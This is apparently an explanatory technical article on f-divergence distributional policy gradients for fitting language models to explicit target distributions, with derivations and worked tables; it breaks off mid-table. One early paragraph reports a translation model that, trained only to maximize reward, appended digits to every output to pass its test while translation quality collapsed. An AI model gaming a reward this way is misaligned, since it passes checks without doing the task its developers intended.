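# Fitting language models to an explicit target distribution with f-divergence policy gradients

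## Background: training toward a distribution that can be scored but not sampled

A language model is a probability distribution over texts, and fine-tuning changes that distribution. In most fine-tuning methods, a developer supplies examples or a reward without specifying the distribution that should result, then looks at what the trained model produces. In distribution matching, the developer first writes a formula for how often the tuned model should produce each possible text (the target distribution), then trains the model to match it as closely as possible. The f-divergences are a large family of measures of how much two distributions differ, and f-DPG, short for f-divergence distributional policy gradient, is a training method that works with any of them.

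### Texts, probabilities and rewards

Nearly all large language models are autoregressive. They write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step they compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text x:

π(x) = π(x₁) · π(x₂ | x₁) · π(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Suppose a text x has three tokens, the last of them an end marker, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 in turn. The probability of the whole text is then π(x) = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probabilities at each step sum to 1, so the probabilities of all texts do too. It takes little compute to draw a text by picking tokens in turn, or to score a text from elsewhere by multiplying its step probabilities. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes ordinary training, which adjusts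 the model's parameters to lower −log π(x) on large amounts of existing text.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given state. Here the policy π is the language model being trained, the action is the next token, and the state is the text so far. The reference model a is the same model before this training, and it serves as the standard of good writing. Open-ended generation has no set of correct answers to check against, as Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) note in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, so researchers commonly use closeness to the pretrained model as a stand-in for fluency.

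A reward r(x) is a number assigned to a complete text x. It can come from a program (1 if a proof checker accepts the proof, 0 if not) or from a second model that predicts human preferences. The obvious objective, the highest average reward, takes no account of variety. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, with a yes/no reward, a policy that always gives the same correct answer does exactly as well as one that produces every correct answer at its natural rate.

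Plain reward maximization can also lead a model to earn reward without doing the intended task. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a small translation model was meant to render English number words as digits. Trained only to maximize reward, the model learned to append all the digits to the end of each translation. Its outputs passed the test, but translation quality collapsed.

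### Why the target is easy to score and hard to sample

A target distribution restores the variety by combining the reward with the reference model. In the simplest case, the unnormalized score is P(x) = a(x)b(x), where a(x) is the reference model's probability of the text and b(x) is 1 if the text passes some test and 0 otherwise. To compute P for a given text, we run the reference model and the test, then multiply their results. The target is p(x) = P(x)/Z, where the partition function Z is the sum of P over all texts.

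Nobody can compute that sum, Z, directly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of length 100. But Z can be estimated by sampling, and it cancels out of the ratio of two texts' target probabilities. The larger problem, as Khalifa and colleagues observe, is that even knowing Z gives no way to draw texts from p.

To write from p one token at a time, one would need its next-token probabilities. For the score above, these are proportional to

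a(next token | text so far) × (the chance that the reference model, continuing from there, ends with a text that passes).

The reference model already computes the first factor. The second is an average over every possible ending, and the test b can't be used to shortcut it because b is defined only for complete texts. For example, if b tests whether a Python function compiles, it has no value for half a function.

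Some of these target distributions can be sampled, but inefficiently. If the score is a yes/no test, one can generate drafts with the reference model and discard those that fail, which is called rejection sampling. The number of drafts needed depends on how often they pass. The translation model of Korbak and colleagues wrote number words as digits in 0.6% of its outputs, so every acceptable text would take about 170 drafts. With a more general score, rejection sampling also requires an upper bound on the ratio between the score and the drafting model's probability, which is often unavailable. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which alters a text step by step until its distribution settles, has guarantees in the limit, but it is slow and it is hard to tell when it has finished.

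The alternative is to train a policy once to approximate p. In the translation experiment, the policy trained this way used digits in about 70% of its outputs, with almost no loss of translation quality.

### Measuring the distance: KL in two directions

The most common measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p || q) = E over x drawn from p of log( p(x) / q(x) )

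E stands for the average. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value. The forward KL, KL(p || π), averages over texts from the target, while the reverse KL, KL(π || p), averages over texts from the policy.

An example with two outcomes, A and B, shows how forward and reverse KL differ. Suppose the target gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives A 0.99 and B 0.01. With natural logarithms, the forward KL is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.61. The reverse KL is 0.99·ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01·ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.64.

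| Target (A, B) | Policy (A, B) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.999, 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In the first row, the policy has nearly stopped producing B. Both divergences contain the same large log-ratio for B, but the forward KL weights it by the target's probability, 0.5, and the reverse KL by the policy's, 0.01. As the policy's probability of B approaches zero, the forward KL grows without limit, while the reverse KL never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.693). The third row shows the opposite mistake, where half of the policy's output has very little probability under the target, and the reverse KL is larger.

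The reverse KL is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the target. This matters for targets built from a yes/no test, which give most texts zero probability, because ordinary language models give every text some probability.

### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

Because of this asymmetry, researchers commonly call the reverse KL mode-seeking and the forward KL mass-covering. A policy that minimizes the reverse KL tends to concentrate on a few high-probability regions (modes) of the target and leave out the rest. A policy that minimizes the forward KL tends to spread over everything the target contains, even if that puts some probability on texts the target excludes.

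These are tendencies, and they depend on whether the policy can match the target p exactly. If it can, both divergences have the same optimum, because both are zero when π equals p. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) stress in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* that the optima differ when no setting of the policy's parameters reproduces p.

Dymetman gives an example small enough to compute exactly. The texts are three symbols long, over an alphabet of three, and a text passes if its first and last symbols agree. About 35% of the reference model's texts pass. The policy sees only the previous symbol, so it has no access to the first symbol when it generates the third, and it cannot match the target. Under forward KL, only 39% of the best such policy's texts pass.

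For reverse KL, Dymetman had to soften the target by giving failing texts a small probability, because the divergence would otherwise be infinite. With moderate softening, the policy learned to repeat a symbol, the only strategy available to it, and 97% of its output was 000, 111 or 222. With less softening, 99.3% was 000. In both cases, the six other valid texts almost never appeared, though they hold about half of the target's probability. Neither policy matches the target well, since one fails the test three times in five and the other produces almost nothing but 000.

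Dymetman calls the collapse a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. In the same experiment, a policy that could look back two symbols, and so could match the target, still collapsed under gradient descent on the reverse KL at the strongest settings. The collapse therefore depends on the path training takes as well as on whether the policy is too weak for its target.

Further evidence comes from distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's next-token probabilities. This is an easier setting, since the teacher can be sampled, and the results are mixed:

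- In the mathematics experiments of *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), students trained with reverse KL were consistently more accurate than students trained with forward KL. With long outputs, their entropy (how widely the next-token probabilities spread) came close to collapse. This is the textbook pattern.
- According to an analysis in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), the mode-seeking bias disappears when the gap between student and teacher grows too large, and the student ends up with more entropy than its teacher. That happened in toy experiments. The same work found no such average effect of reverse KL in its language models.
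- The shared optimum requires a student with enough capacity and an optimizer that finds the global minimum. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) makes the point that both conditions rarely hold.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection. It shows that the intuition does not necessarily carry over to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the direction of the penalty changes the target itself. The two labels are safest to use when the target stays fixed and only the divergence varies.

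### Two identities that make training possible

Minimizing a divergence to p by gradient descent seems to require texts from p. Two standard identities get around this. The first is the score-function gradient, also known as REINFORCE, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters:

∇ E over x from π of r(x) = E over x from π of r(x) ∇log π(x)

Draw texts from the policy, and push up the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward.

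The second is importance sampling, which holds for any function g as long as the policy gives some probability to every text that the target contains:

E over x from p of g(x) = E over x from π of (p(x)/π(x)) g(x)

Importance sampling estimates an average over the target distribution using texts drawn from a different distribution. It weights each text by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the distribution it was drawn from.

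The original DPG method combines the forward KL with importance sampling. Lowering the forward KL means raising the average of log π(x) over texts from the target p. Importance sampling turns this into an average over the policy's own texts, with p(x)/π(x) taking the place of the reward in REINFORCE. Unlike a fixed reward, this ratio falls as the policy becomes more likely to produce the text. For example, a text with target probability 0.004 and policy probability 0.001 has a weight of 4, which drops to 1 once the policy probability reaches 0.004. When every weight is 1, the gradient updates cancel on average, so training on average stops changing the policy.

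Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that the update resembles reward maximization only in form. The average of P(x)/π(x) over the policy's own texts is Z for any policy, so changing the policy cannot increase it.

### From DPG to α-DPG

Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) introduced DPG in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* ("energy-based" is the older term for a model that supplies an unnormalized score). They tested it on synthetic strings of 30 binary digits. Training converged badly when they sampled from the policy itself, so they sampled from a second model and replaced it with the policy whenever the policy fit the target better. Khalifa and colleagues moved to GPT-2 and real text, with requirements on each text (it must be about sports) or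 on the whole collection (half the texts must mention a woman). The 2021 paper with the translation experiment extended DPG to conditional tasks, where each prompt has its own target and its own Z, and also covered summarization and code. All of these papers minimized the forward KL. Go and colleagues then derived f-DPG for any f-divergence and compared four divergences on thirteen tasks. Most recently, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) introduced α-DPG in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. A single parameter, α, moves the objective between forward and reverse KL, and they tested the method on formal theorem proving with a model of 7 billion parameters. Marc Dymetman is an author of every paper in this line, so their comparisons with other methods all involve one of DPG's original developers.

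One advantage of defining an explicit target distribution is that it separates the choice of what the model should produce from the choice of how to train it, which reward maximization combines. Once the target is defined, the remaining choices are which divergence to minimize and how to minimize it.

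## Writing down the target distribution

The score a(x)b(x) is the simplest case of a general recipe, in which the developer multiplies the reference model's probability by a factor that makes some texts more likely and others less. Go and colleagues use three kinds of factor:

| Target | Score P(x) | What the developer supplies | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | a(x)b(x) | a yes/no test b | rules that every text must obey |
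| Reward-tilted | a(x)exp(r(x)/β) | a reward r and a strength β | qualities that come in degrees |
| Moment-constrained | a(x)exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …) | features φ and the average wanted for each | properties of the output as a whole |

Every score contains a(x), so the target keeps the reference model's fluency and its gaps. A text that the reference model almost never writes stays rare unless the other factor in its score is very large.

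### The filter target

A filter target suits a rule without exceptions: no curse words, or code that compiles. The sum of a(x)b(x) over all texts is the share of the reference model's output that passes the test, so Z is simply the pass rate, and

p(x) = a(x)/Z if x passes, and 0 if it fails.

Every passing text becomes more likely by the same factor, 1/Z. If one text in a thousand passes, that factor is 1,000. A passing text that was twice as likely as another before filtering is still twice as likely afterwards.

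Kruszewski and colleagues give an example with three possible texts. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, and the checker rejects the middle one, so Z is 0.66 and the target is (0.5, 0, 0.5).

Other distributions obey the rule too, including one that always produces the first text. The filter target is the one that departs least from the reference model, as measured by KL(p || a). To see why, take any distribution c that produces only passing texts. On those texts p(x)/a(x) equals 1/Z, so

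KL(c || a) = E over x from c of [ log(c(x)/p(x)) + log(p(x)/a(x)) ] = KL(c || p) + log(1/Z).

The last term is the same for every c. The term before it vanishes only when c equals p, so p is the unique minimum. The three-text example shows the sum at work:

| Distribution c | KL from c to the target | KL from c to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.8, 0, 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
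| 1, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 1.11 |

The direction of the KL matters because the reference model generates some failing texts. KL(a || c) is therefore infinite for every c that obeys the rule and can't be used to rank them. The KL used here compares the target with the reference model and doesn't restrict the choice of divergence for training.

### The reward-tilted target

Helpfulness and sentiment come in degrees, and a yes/no test throws that information away. The reward-tilted target keeps it. For two texts x and y,

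p(x)/p(y) = a(x)/a(y) × exp((r(x) − r(y))/β).

If one text's reward exceeds another's by β, a positive number, the odds of the first over the second are about 2.7 times what they were under the reference model. A small β therefore shifts the distribution strongly toward high-reward texts. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the usual way of training on human preferences, implicitly has the same target.

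The formula depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because Z cancels it. A value of β copied from another project is meaningful only if the rewards have the same scale.

With a 0/1 reward, the tilt weights passing texts by exp(1/β) and failing texts by 1, so it multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, this is e¹⁰, or about 22,026.

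Go and colleagues trained GPT-2 to include a particular word, using four words of different rarity. The reference model uses "amazing" in 1 text per 1,000, which is odds of 1 to 999. After the tilt the odds are 22,026 to 999, and the word appears in 96% of target texts. The same calculation for all four words, at three values of β, gives:

| Word | Reference model | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | Filter target |
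|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 1 per 1,000 | 13% | 96% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| "restaurant" | 6 per 10,000 | 8% | 93% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| "amusing" | 6 per 100,000 | 0.9% | 57% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| "Wikileaks" | 8 per million | 0.1% | 15% | over 99.9% | 100% |

Suppose a policy trained toward the β = 0.1 target uses "Wikileaks" in 15% of its samples, compared with 96% for "amazing". The policy may match its target perfectly, even though the lower figure looks like a training failure. An alignment score is hard to interpret without the target's own score.

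The result also depends heavily on how often the reference model uses the word. Khalifa and colleagues report that 8 in 100,000 GPT-2 texts contain "Wikileaks", ten times the later figure. At that rate, 64% of texts from the β = 0.1 target would contain the word. It makes sense to measure the reference rate before choosing β.

A developer who knows what share of texts should pass can solve for β directly:

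β = 1 / ln(wanted odds / reference odds)

Reaching 99% requires a β of about 0.087 for "amazing" and about 0.061 for "Wikileaks". "Wikileaks" is 125 times rarer, but its β is only 30% lower because β depends on the logarithm of the odds.

### From tilt to filter as β shrinks

As β falls toward zero, the failing texts vanish from the tilted target and it turns into the filter target. Kruszewski and colleagues derive the exact distance between the two in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all texts. Writing p_β for the tilted target and p for the filter target, with a pass rate Z strictly between 0 and 1,

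TV(p_β, p) = e^(−1/β)(1 − Z) / (Z + e^(−1/β)(1 − Z)).

The right-hand side is also the probability that the tilted target gives to texts that fail the test. Both distributions keep the passing texts in the reference model's proportions, so they differ only in how much probability they give to failing texts. For the four words at β = 0.1, the distances between the two distributions are 0.04, 0.07, 0.43 and 0.85. As β goes to zero, e^(−1/β) does too, and so does the distance.

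At any positive β, failing texts keep a little probability, so the reverse KL is finite. Go and colleagues could therefore run the reverse-KL version of their method on the words only if they used the tilted target.

With a graded reward, the target instead concentrates on the texts with the highest reward as β approaches zero. If only one text has that reward, the target has no diversity, and no choice of divergence can restore it.

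### A classifier's probability as the reward

For their sentiment experiment, Go and colleagues used a classifier that returns the probability φ(x) that a text is positive. They set r(x) = log φ(x) and β = 0.1, a value within the range that earlier work on human preferences had explored. Since

exp(log φ(x) / 0.1) = φ(x)¹⁰,

the target weights each text by the tenth power of the classifier's probability. A text with φ = 0.99 gets a weight of 0.90, a text with φ = 0.9 gets 0.35, and a text with φ = 0.5 gets 0.001. The score is graded, but the target behaves much like a soft filter for texts that the classifier is nearly sure about.

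The logarithm comes from how developers train reward models on human choices. Under the standard model, a person choosing among several texts picks text x with probability proportional to exp(r(x)). If people pick in proportion to some internal score φ(x), then r = log φ reproduces their choice probabilities exactly.

At β = 1 the target would be proportional to a(x)φ(x). If each text receives a positive label with probability φ(x), then by Bayes' rule this is the distribution of the reference model's texts given a positive label. Setting β = 0.1 is like drawing ten independent labels and keeping the text only if all ten are positive, which may favor high-scoring texts more strongly than the developer intends. A classifier's confidence differs from a text's warmth, so a plainly worded compliment may score higher than a subtle and more enthusiastic one.

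For graded rewards, the target's average reward at a given β has no simple formula, but a developer can estimate it before any training. The developer samples a batch of texts from the reference model, weights each text by exp(r(x)/β), and takes the weighted average of the rewards. Estimating averages this way is also the main step in fitting a moment-constrained target.

### The moment-constrained target

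Some requirements apply to a model's outputs as a whole. If half of all generated biographies should be about women, a single biography of a man doesn't break the rule, so a test or reward defined on one text can't express it directly. Khalifa and colleagues handle this by choosing features φᵢ(x) and a target average (a "moment") for each. A feature can be binary, such as 1 if the text is about a woman and 0 if not, or a graded score. The coefficients λᵢ must then be set so that the distribution has those averages.

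With a single binary feature, λ is simple to calculate. Khalifa and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 tuned on Wikipedia biographies, and 7.4% of the texts it generated were about women. In 1,000 such texts, 74 are about women and 926 are not. Multiplying the weight of each of the 74 by 926/74, or about 12.5, gives the two groups equal total weight, so λ = ln 12.5 = 2.53. The result is the same distribution as a reward-tilted target with a 0/1 reward and β = 1/2.53, or about 0.40, except that the developer calculated the strength of the tilt from a chosen share of texts about women instead of setting it directly.

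Several features usually interact. Raising the share of scientists may lower the share of athletes and also change the share of women. The coefficients then need a numerical search, which Khalifa and colleagues run as follows:

1. Draw a large batch of texts from the reference model and compute the features of each.
2. For a trial set of coefficients, give each text the weight exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …).
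3. Estimate the target's average for each feature: sum weight times feature over the batch, then divide by the sum of the weights.
4. Adjust the coefficients by gradient descent to shrink the squared distance between the estimated and the wanted averages, and repeat from step 2.

The search takes little compute because it reuses one batch and doesn't involve the policy. However, Khalifa and colleagues stop when the squared distance falls below 0.01, which for a single feature allows an error of almost 0.1. A target meant to contain 50% women could therefore contain little more than 40%, and a tighter tolerance would take little extra compute. The batch must also include enough examples of each feature. "Wikileaks" occurs in 8 texts per million, so a batch of 100,000 contains on average less than one example, and weighting can't make up for missing examples.

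The result is again the distribution closest to the reference model, this time among all those with the wanted averages. The logarithm of p(x)/a(x) is λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + … − log Z. Its average depends only on the feature averages, so it is the same for every distribution c that meets the constraints. It follows that

KL(c || a) = KL(c || p) + KL(p || a),

and the minimum is at c = p. Khalifa and colleagues call this the Pythagorean identity, after the theorem about right triangles. If the reference model gave every text the same probability, the target would be the distribution with the highest entropy that meets the constraints, as in the maximum entropy principle of statistics. The argument covers the reward-tilted target as well: if the reward is the only feature and λ = 1/β, the tilted target is the closest to the reference among all distributions with the same average reward.

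Because the target is the closest distribution to the reference model that meets the constraints, it also keeps the reference model's proportions among texts that the constraints don't distinguish. In the example above, every biography of a woman gets the same factor of 12.5. If most of the women in the reference model's biographies are actresses, most of the women in the target are actresses too. A developer who wants a different mix of professions has to add features for profession. In one experiment, Khalifa and colleagues constrained four professions at once, setting science and art at 40% each and business and sports at 10% each. In the reference model, science was at 1.5% and sports at 19.5%.

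Graded features work the same way. Go and colleagues used a classifier that scores the regard a sentence shows for a group of people. GPT-2 averaged 0.385 on a prompt about Muslims, and they set the desired average to 0.568, the value for Christians. The constraint fixes only the average, so the target distribution still contains some hostile sentences.

A target can combine a hard rule with a population-level property, for example when every biography must be about a scientist and half must be about women. If the hard rule is also written as an exponential factor, its coefficient grows without bound, because any finite coefficient leaves some probability on texts that break the rule. Khalifa and colleagues cap the coefficient at a large value and accept a close approximation. The exact target is proportional to a(x)b(x)exp(λφ(x)), where b is the test for scientists and φ is the feature for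 women.

Fitting the coefficients determines the target distribution, but a policy trained toward it can still fall short. Khalifa and colleagues trained a policy toward equal shares of biographies about women and men, and roughly 36% of the biographies it generated were about women, up from 7.4%.

### One target per prompt

When the model answers prompts, each prompt c has its own target. For a filter it is

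p_c(x) = a(x | c) b(x, c) / Z_c,

where the test can look at the prompt as well as the text. Training then lowers the divergence between policy and target on average over a set of prompts.

For news summaries, Go and colleagues tested whether the summary named at least four people, places or organizations, and whether all of those names occurred in the article. Without the minimum, a summary with no names would pass. For code, the prompt was the first line of a Python function, and the test was whether the completed function ran without an error. In the theorem-proving work of Kruszewski and colleagues, the prompt is a statement to prove, and the test is whether a proof checker accepts the proof.

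Z_c is the reference model's pass rate on a given prompt, and training has to estimate it for each prompt. Each correct proof becomes twice as likely in the target if the reference model proves the theorem in half of its attempts, and a hundred times as likely if it succeeds once in a hundred. In both cases, the target contains only correct proofs, with the same relative probabilities as in the reference model. If the reference model can never pass on a prompt, Z_c is zero and the target does not exist. Kruszewski and colleagues trained on about 10,000 problems already known to be solvable.

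A reward-tilted target treats easy and hard prompts less evenly. With a 0/1 reward and β = 0.1, the target passes more than 99.99% of the time on a prompt where the reference model passes 50% of the time. If the reference model passes only 8 times per million, the rate for "Wikileaks", the target passes 15% of the time. The target therefore fails most often where the reference model is weakest. A reward model that scores all answers to one question two points too high doesn't change the target, because the constant cancels within that prompt.

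A moment constraint that requires half of the biographies to be about women for every prompt needs a separate λ for each prompt, and some prompts can't sensibly meet it, such as one that already names a man. A single λ for all prompts can bring the overall average to 50% and let individual prompts differ.

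## The gradient for any f-divergence and the score it gives each sample

Training reduces the gap between the policy and the target, as measured by a divergence. Go and colleagues derive one gradient formula that covers many divergences, including forward and reverse KL. The formula assigns each sampled text a pseudo-reward, a number that depends only on the ratio between the text's target probability and its policy probability. The choice of divergence determines how the pseudo-reward depends on that ratio.

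### Building a divergence from a convex function

An f-divergence starts from a function f(t) of a positive number t. The function must be convex, meaning that its slope never decreases, and it must equal zero at t = 1. If the target gives every text some probability, the divergence is

D_f(π || p) = E over x from p of f(π(x)/p(x)).

The ratio t = π(x)/p(x) is above 1 for texts the policy produces too often and below 1 for texts it produces too rarely. Its average over the target is 1. The average of a convex function is never less than its value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so the divergence is at least f(1), which is zero.

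Setting f(t) = −log t gives the forward KL, the average of log(p(x)/π(x)) over the target. Setting f(t) = t log t gives the reverse KL, because the extra factor π(x)/p(x) turns an average over the target into an average over the policy. Some papers write D_f(p || π) instead, and there −log t gives the reverse KL, so the order of the arguments matters when copying a formula. Swapping the arguments is equivalent to replacing f(t) with t·f(1/t).

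A filter target gives failing texts zero probability, so for them the ratio has no value. The full definition handles them with a separate term:

D_f(π || p) = [sum over texts with p(x) > 0 of p(x) f(π(x)/p(x))] + f′(∞) · π(forbidden).

Here π(forbidden) is the total probability the policy gives to texts with p(x) = 0, and f′(∞) is the limit of f(t)/t as t grows. The term comes from treating a forbidden text as one with a tiny target probability ε. Such a text contributes ε·f(π(x)/ε), which equals π(x)·f(t)/t with t = π(x)/ε. As ε shrinks to zero, t grows without limit and the contribution approaches π(x)·f′(∞).

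### The gradient theorem

The theorem of Go and colleagues is

∇D_f(π || p) = E over x from π of f′(π(x)/p(x)) ∇log π(x),

where f′ is the derivative of f, and a forbidden text gets the value f′(∞). The proof takes three steps.

1. The target doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so only π changes. For a text the target allows, the chain rule gives the gradient of p(x) f(π(x)/p(x)) as p(x) · f′(π(x)/p(x)) · ∇π(x)/p(x). The two factors of p(x) cancel and leave f′(π(x)/p(x)) ∇π(x).
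2. For a forbidden text, the gradient of f′(∞)π(x) is f′(∞)∇π(x).
3. Since ∇π(x) = π(x)∇log π(x), every text contributes π(x) times a weight times ∇log π(x). Summing over texts with the weight π(x) in front is the same as averaging over samples from the policy.

Because of the cancellation in the first step, the gradient is an average over the policy, even though the divergence is defined as an average over the target p. Training therefore needs no texts from p. A developer draws texts from the policy, computes P(x) for each, and divides it by an estimate of Z.

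The divergence can be written as an average over policy samples of (p/π)·f(π/p), but applying REINFORCE to that quantity as if it were a fixed loss generally gives the wrong gradient, because the quantity itself changes with the policy. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, starts from this average and keeps both the REINFORCE term and the term for that change, which add up to the same f′(π/p). For the reverse KL, the second term adds only a constant to each sample's weight, which averages out, so omitting it still gives the right gradient. For the forward KL, omitting it can reverse the direction. A text with p/π = 4 should have its log-probability pushed up with weight 4, but treating the loss as fixed assigns the text a loss of 4·ln 4, or about 5.5, and pushes its log-probability down.

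The definition also includes an f(0) term for target texts that the policy can never produce, and the proof assumes that this term stays constant during training. The theorem therefore requires either that the policy always gives some probability to every target text or that the set of texts it can produce never changes. A standard language model satisfies both conditions because its softmax output gives every token a positive probability. However, sampling settings such as top-p can break the requirement. Top-p sampling removes the least likely tokens at each step, so the samples no longer come from the distribution whose probabilities enter the formula, and some target texts can never appear.

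Even with correct sampling, the theorem describes an average, and a single batch can contain no information. If every text in a batch fails the filter, all of them have the same pseudo-reward. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *PosteriorBench*, where they tested several training methods, including the forward-KL and Jensen–Shannon versions of f-DPG, on filter targets for a model of 0.8 billion parameters. The reference model's texts passed the filter as rarely as once in 100,000. High divergences usually came from failed runs on the rarest behaviors, where the methods had found few passing texts to learn from.

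### Four pseudo-rewards

The pseudo-reward is −f′(π(x)/p(x)), the negative of the weight in the theorem, because training lowers the divergence. A text with a higher pseudo-reward gets a stronger upward push. These are the four cases that Go and colleagues study:

| Divergence | f(t) | Pseudo-reward | f′(∞) | Pseudo-reward of a forbidden text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | p/π | 0 | 0 |
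| Reverse KL | t log t | log(p/π) − 1 | ∞ | −∞ |
| Total variation | 0.5·\|1 − t\| | +0.5 if p > π, −0.5 if p < π | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | t log(2t/(t+1)) + log(2/(t+1)) | log(1 + p/π) − log 2 | log 2 | −log 2 (about −0.69) |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint m = (π + p)/2. It is usually defined as the average of KL(π || m) and KL(p || m), which has a maximum of log 2. The generator in the table gives their sum, which has a maximum of 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39, so comparisons of reported values across papers have to account for this factor of two. Using the sum also doubles the gradient, although the Adam optimizer, which Go and colleagues used, largely cancels a constant factor.

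Because f is convex, f′ never decreases, so the pseudo-reward never falls as p/π rises. All f-divergences therefore rank the texts in the same order, apart from ties, with the most underproduced texts at the top, but the gaps between pseudo-rewards depend on the choice of f.

Adding the same constant to every pseudo-reward doesn't change the average gradient, since ∇log π(x) averages to zero over the policy's own samples. (Subtracting a well-chosen constant, a baseline, reduces noise.) To compare the spacing, the next table subtracts from each smooth pseudo-reward its value at p = π:

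| p/π | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 | 6.91 | 0.5 | 6.22 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.30 | 0.5 | 1.70 |
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −2.30 | −0.5 | −0.60 |
| 0.001 | −0.999 | −6.91 | −0.5 | −0.69 |

The score under the forward KL has no upper limit but cannot fall below −1. Under the reverse KL it is unbounded in both directions, and under total variation it is bounded in both. The Jensen–Shannon score grows logarithmically for increasingly underproduced texts, as the reverse KL score does, but levels off for overproduced ones.

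A text's average effect on the gradient depends as much on how often the policy samples it as on the size of its pseudo-reward. The policy samples a text in the first row a thousand times less often than it should. On average, the forward KL makes up for this almost exactly, because a weight of 999 multiplies a frequency of p/1,000. The reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon push the same text less than 1% as hard. Jensen–Shannon is therefore no better than the reverse KL at recovering a text the policy has nearly lost. Its advantage is that it penalizes overproduced texts less severely, as the lower half of the table shows. The forward KL's correction is noisy because it relies on rare samples with very large weights, and most batches contain none of them.

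A wrong estimate of Z also affects each gradient differently. If the estimate is half the true value, every ratio p/π doubles. The forward-KL gradient then doubles in length and keeps its direction. The reverse-KL pseudo-rewards all rise by log 2, which doesn't change the average gradient. The total-variation pseudo-reward changes from negative to positive for every text whose true ratio lies between 0.5 and 1, so the gradient raises the probability of texts that the policy already overproduces. The Jensen–Shannon pseudo-rewards change less abruptly, but the direction of the gradient still changes.

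### Texts the target forbids

With a filter target, the policy starts as the reference model and puts most of its probability on failing texts. The reverse KL has an infinite f′(∞), so each failing sample gets a pseudo-reward of −∞ and the gradient is unusable. The other three divergences have a finite f′(∞), so their gradients exist.

Under the forward KL, training lowers the probability of a failing text even though its pseudo-reward is 0. The pseudo-reward, p/π, always averages 1 over the policy's samples, so a failing text is below average.

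The reverse KL can still be used with a reward-tilted target. With a 0/1 reward, the pseudo-reward of a passing text at the start of training is 1/β higher than that of a failing text. This gap is 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01, and it grows without limit as the tilted target approaches the filter.

At the first step on a filter target, π = a, so every passing text has the ratio 1/Z and every failing text has the ratio 0. Each of the three usable divergences therefore gives only two pseudo-rewards, which differ by 1/Z for the forward KL, log(1 + 1/Z) for Jensen–Shannon and 1 for total variation. With one prompt, this means the three gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. The choice of divergence starts to affect the direction once the policy has changed the proportions among the passing texts.

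With many prompts, the choice affects the very first step, because each prompt has its own pass rate. Take one prompt that the reference model passes half the time and another that it passes once in a hundred attempts. Multiplying the frequency of passing samples by the difference in pseudo-reward gives each prompt's weight in the average gradient:

| Pass rate | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
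|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.046 | 0.01 |

The forward KL weights the two prompts equally. Jensen–Shannon gives the harder prompt about a twelfth of the easier prompt's weight, and total variation gives it a fiftieth, so the choice of divergence matters to a developer who cares most about hard prompts.

### A worked example with four texts

Suppose there are only four possible texts. The reference model gives them probabilities a = (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05), their rewards are r = (0, 1, 1, 2), and β = 1. The scores a(x)exp(r(x)) are 0.5, 0.815, 0.408 and 0.369. Dividing them by their sum, Z = 2.093, gives the target p = (0.239, 0.390, 0.195, 0.177). The policy should produce the first text about half as often as the reference model does, and the fourth about three and a half times as often.

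At the start of training, with π = a, the pseudo-rewards are:

| Text | π | p | p/π | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.239 | 0.478 | 0.478 | −1.738 | −0.5 | −0.303 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.390 | 1.299 | 1.299 | −0.738 | +0.5 | 0.139 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.195 | 1.299 | 1.299 | −0.738 | +0.5 | 0.139 |
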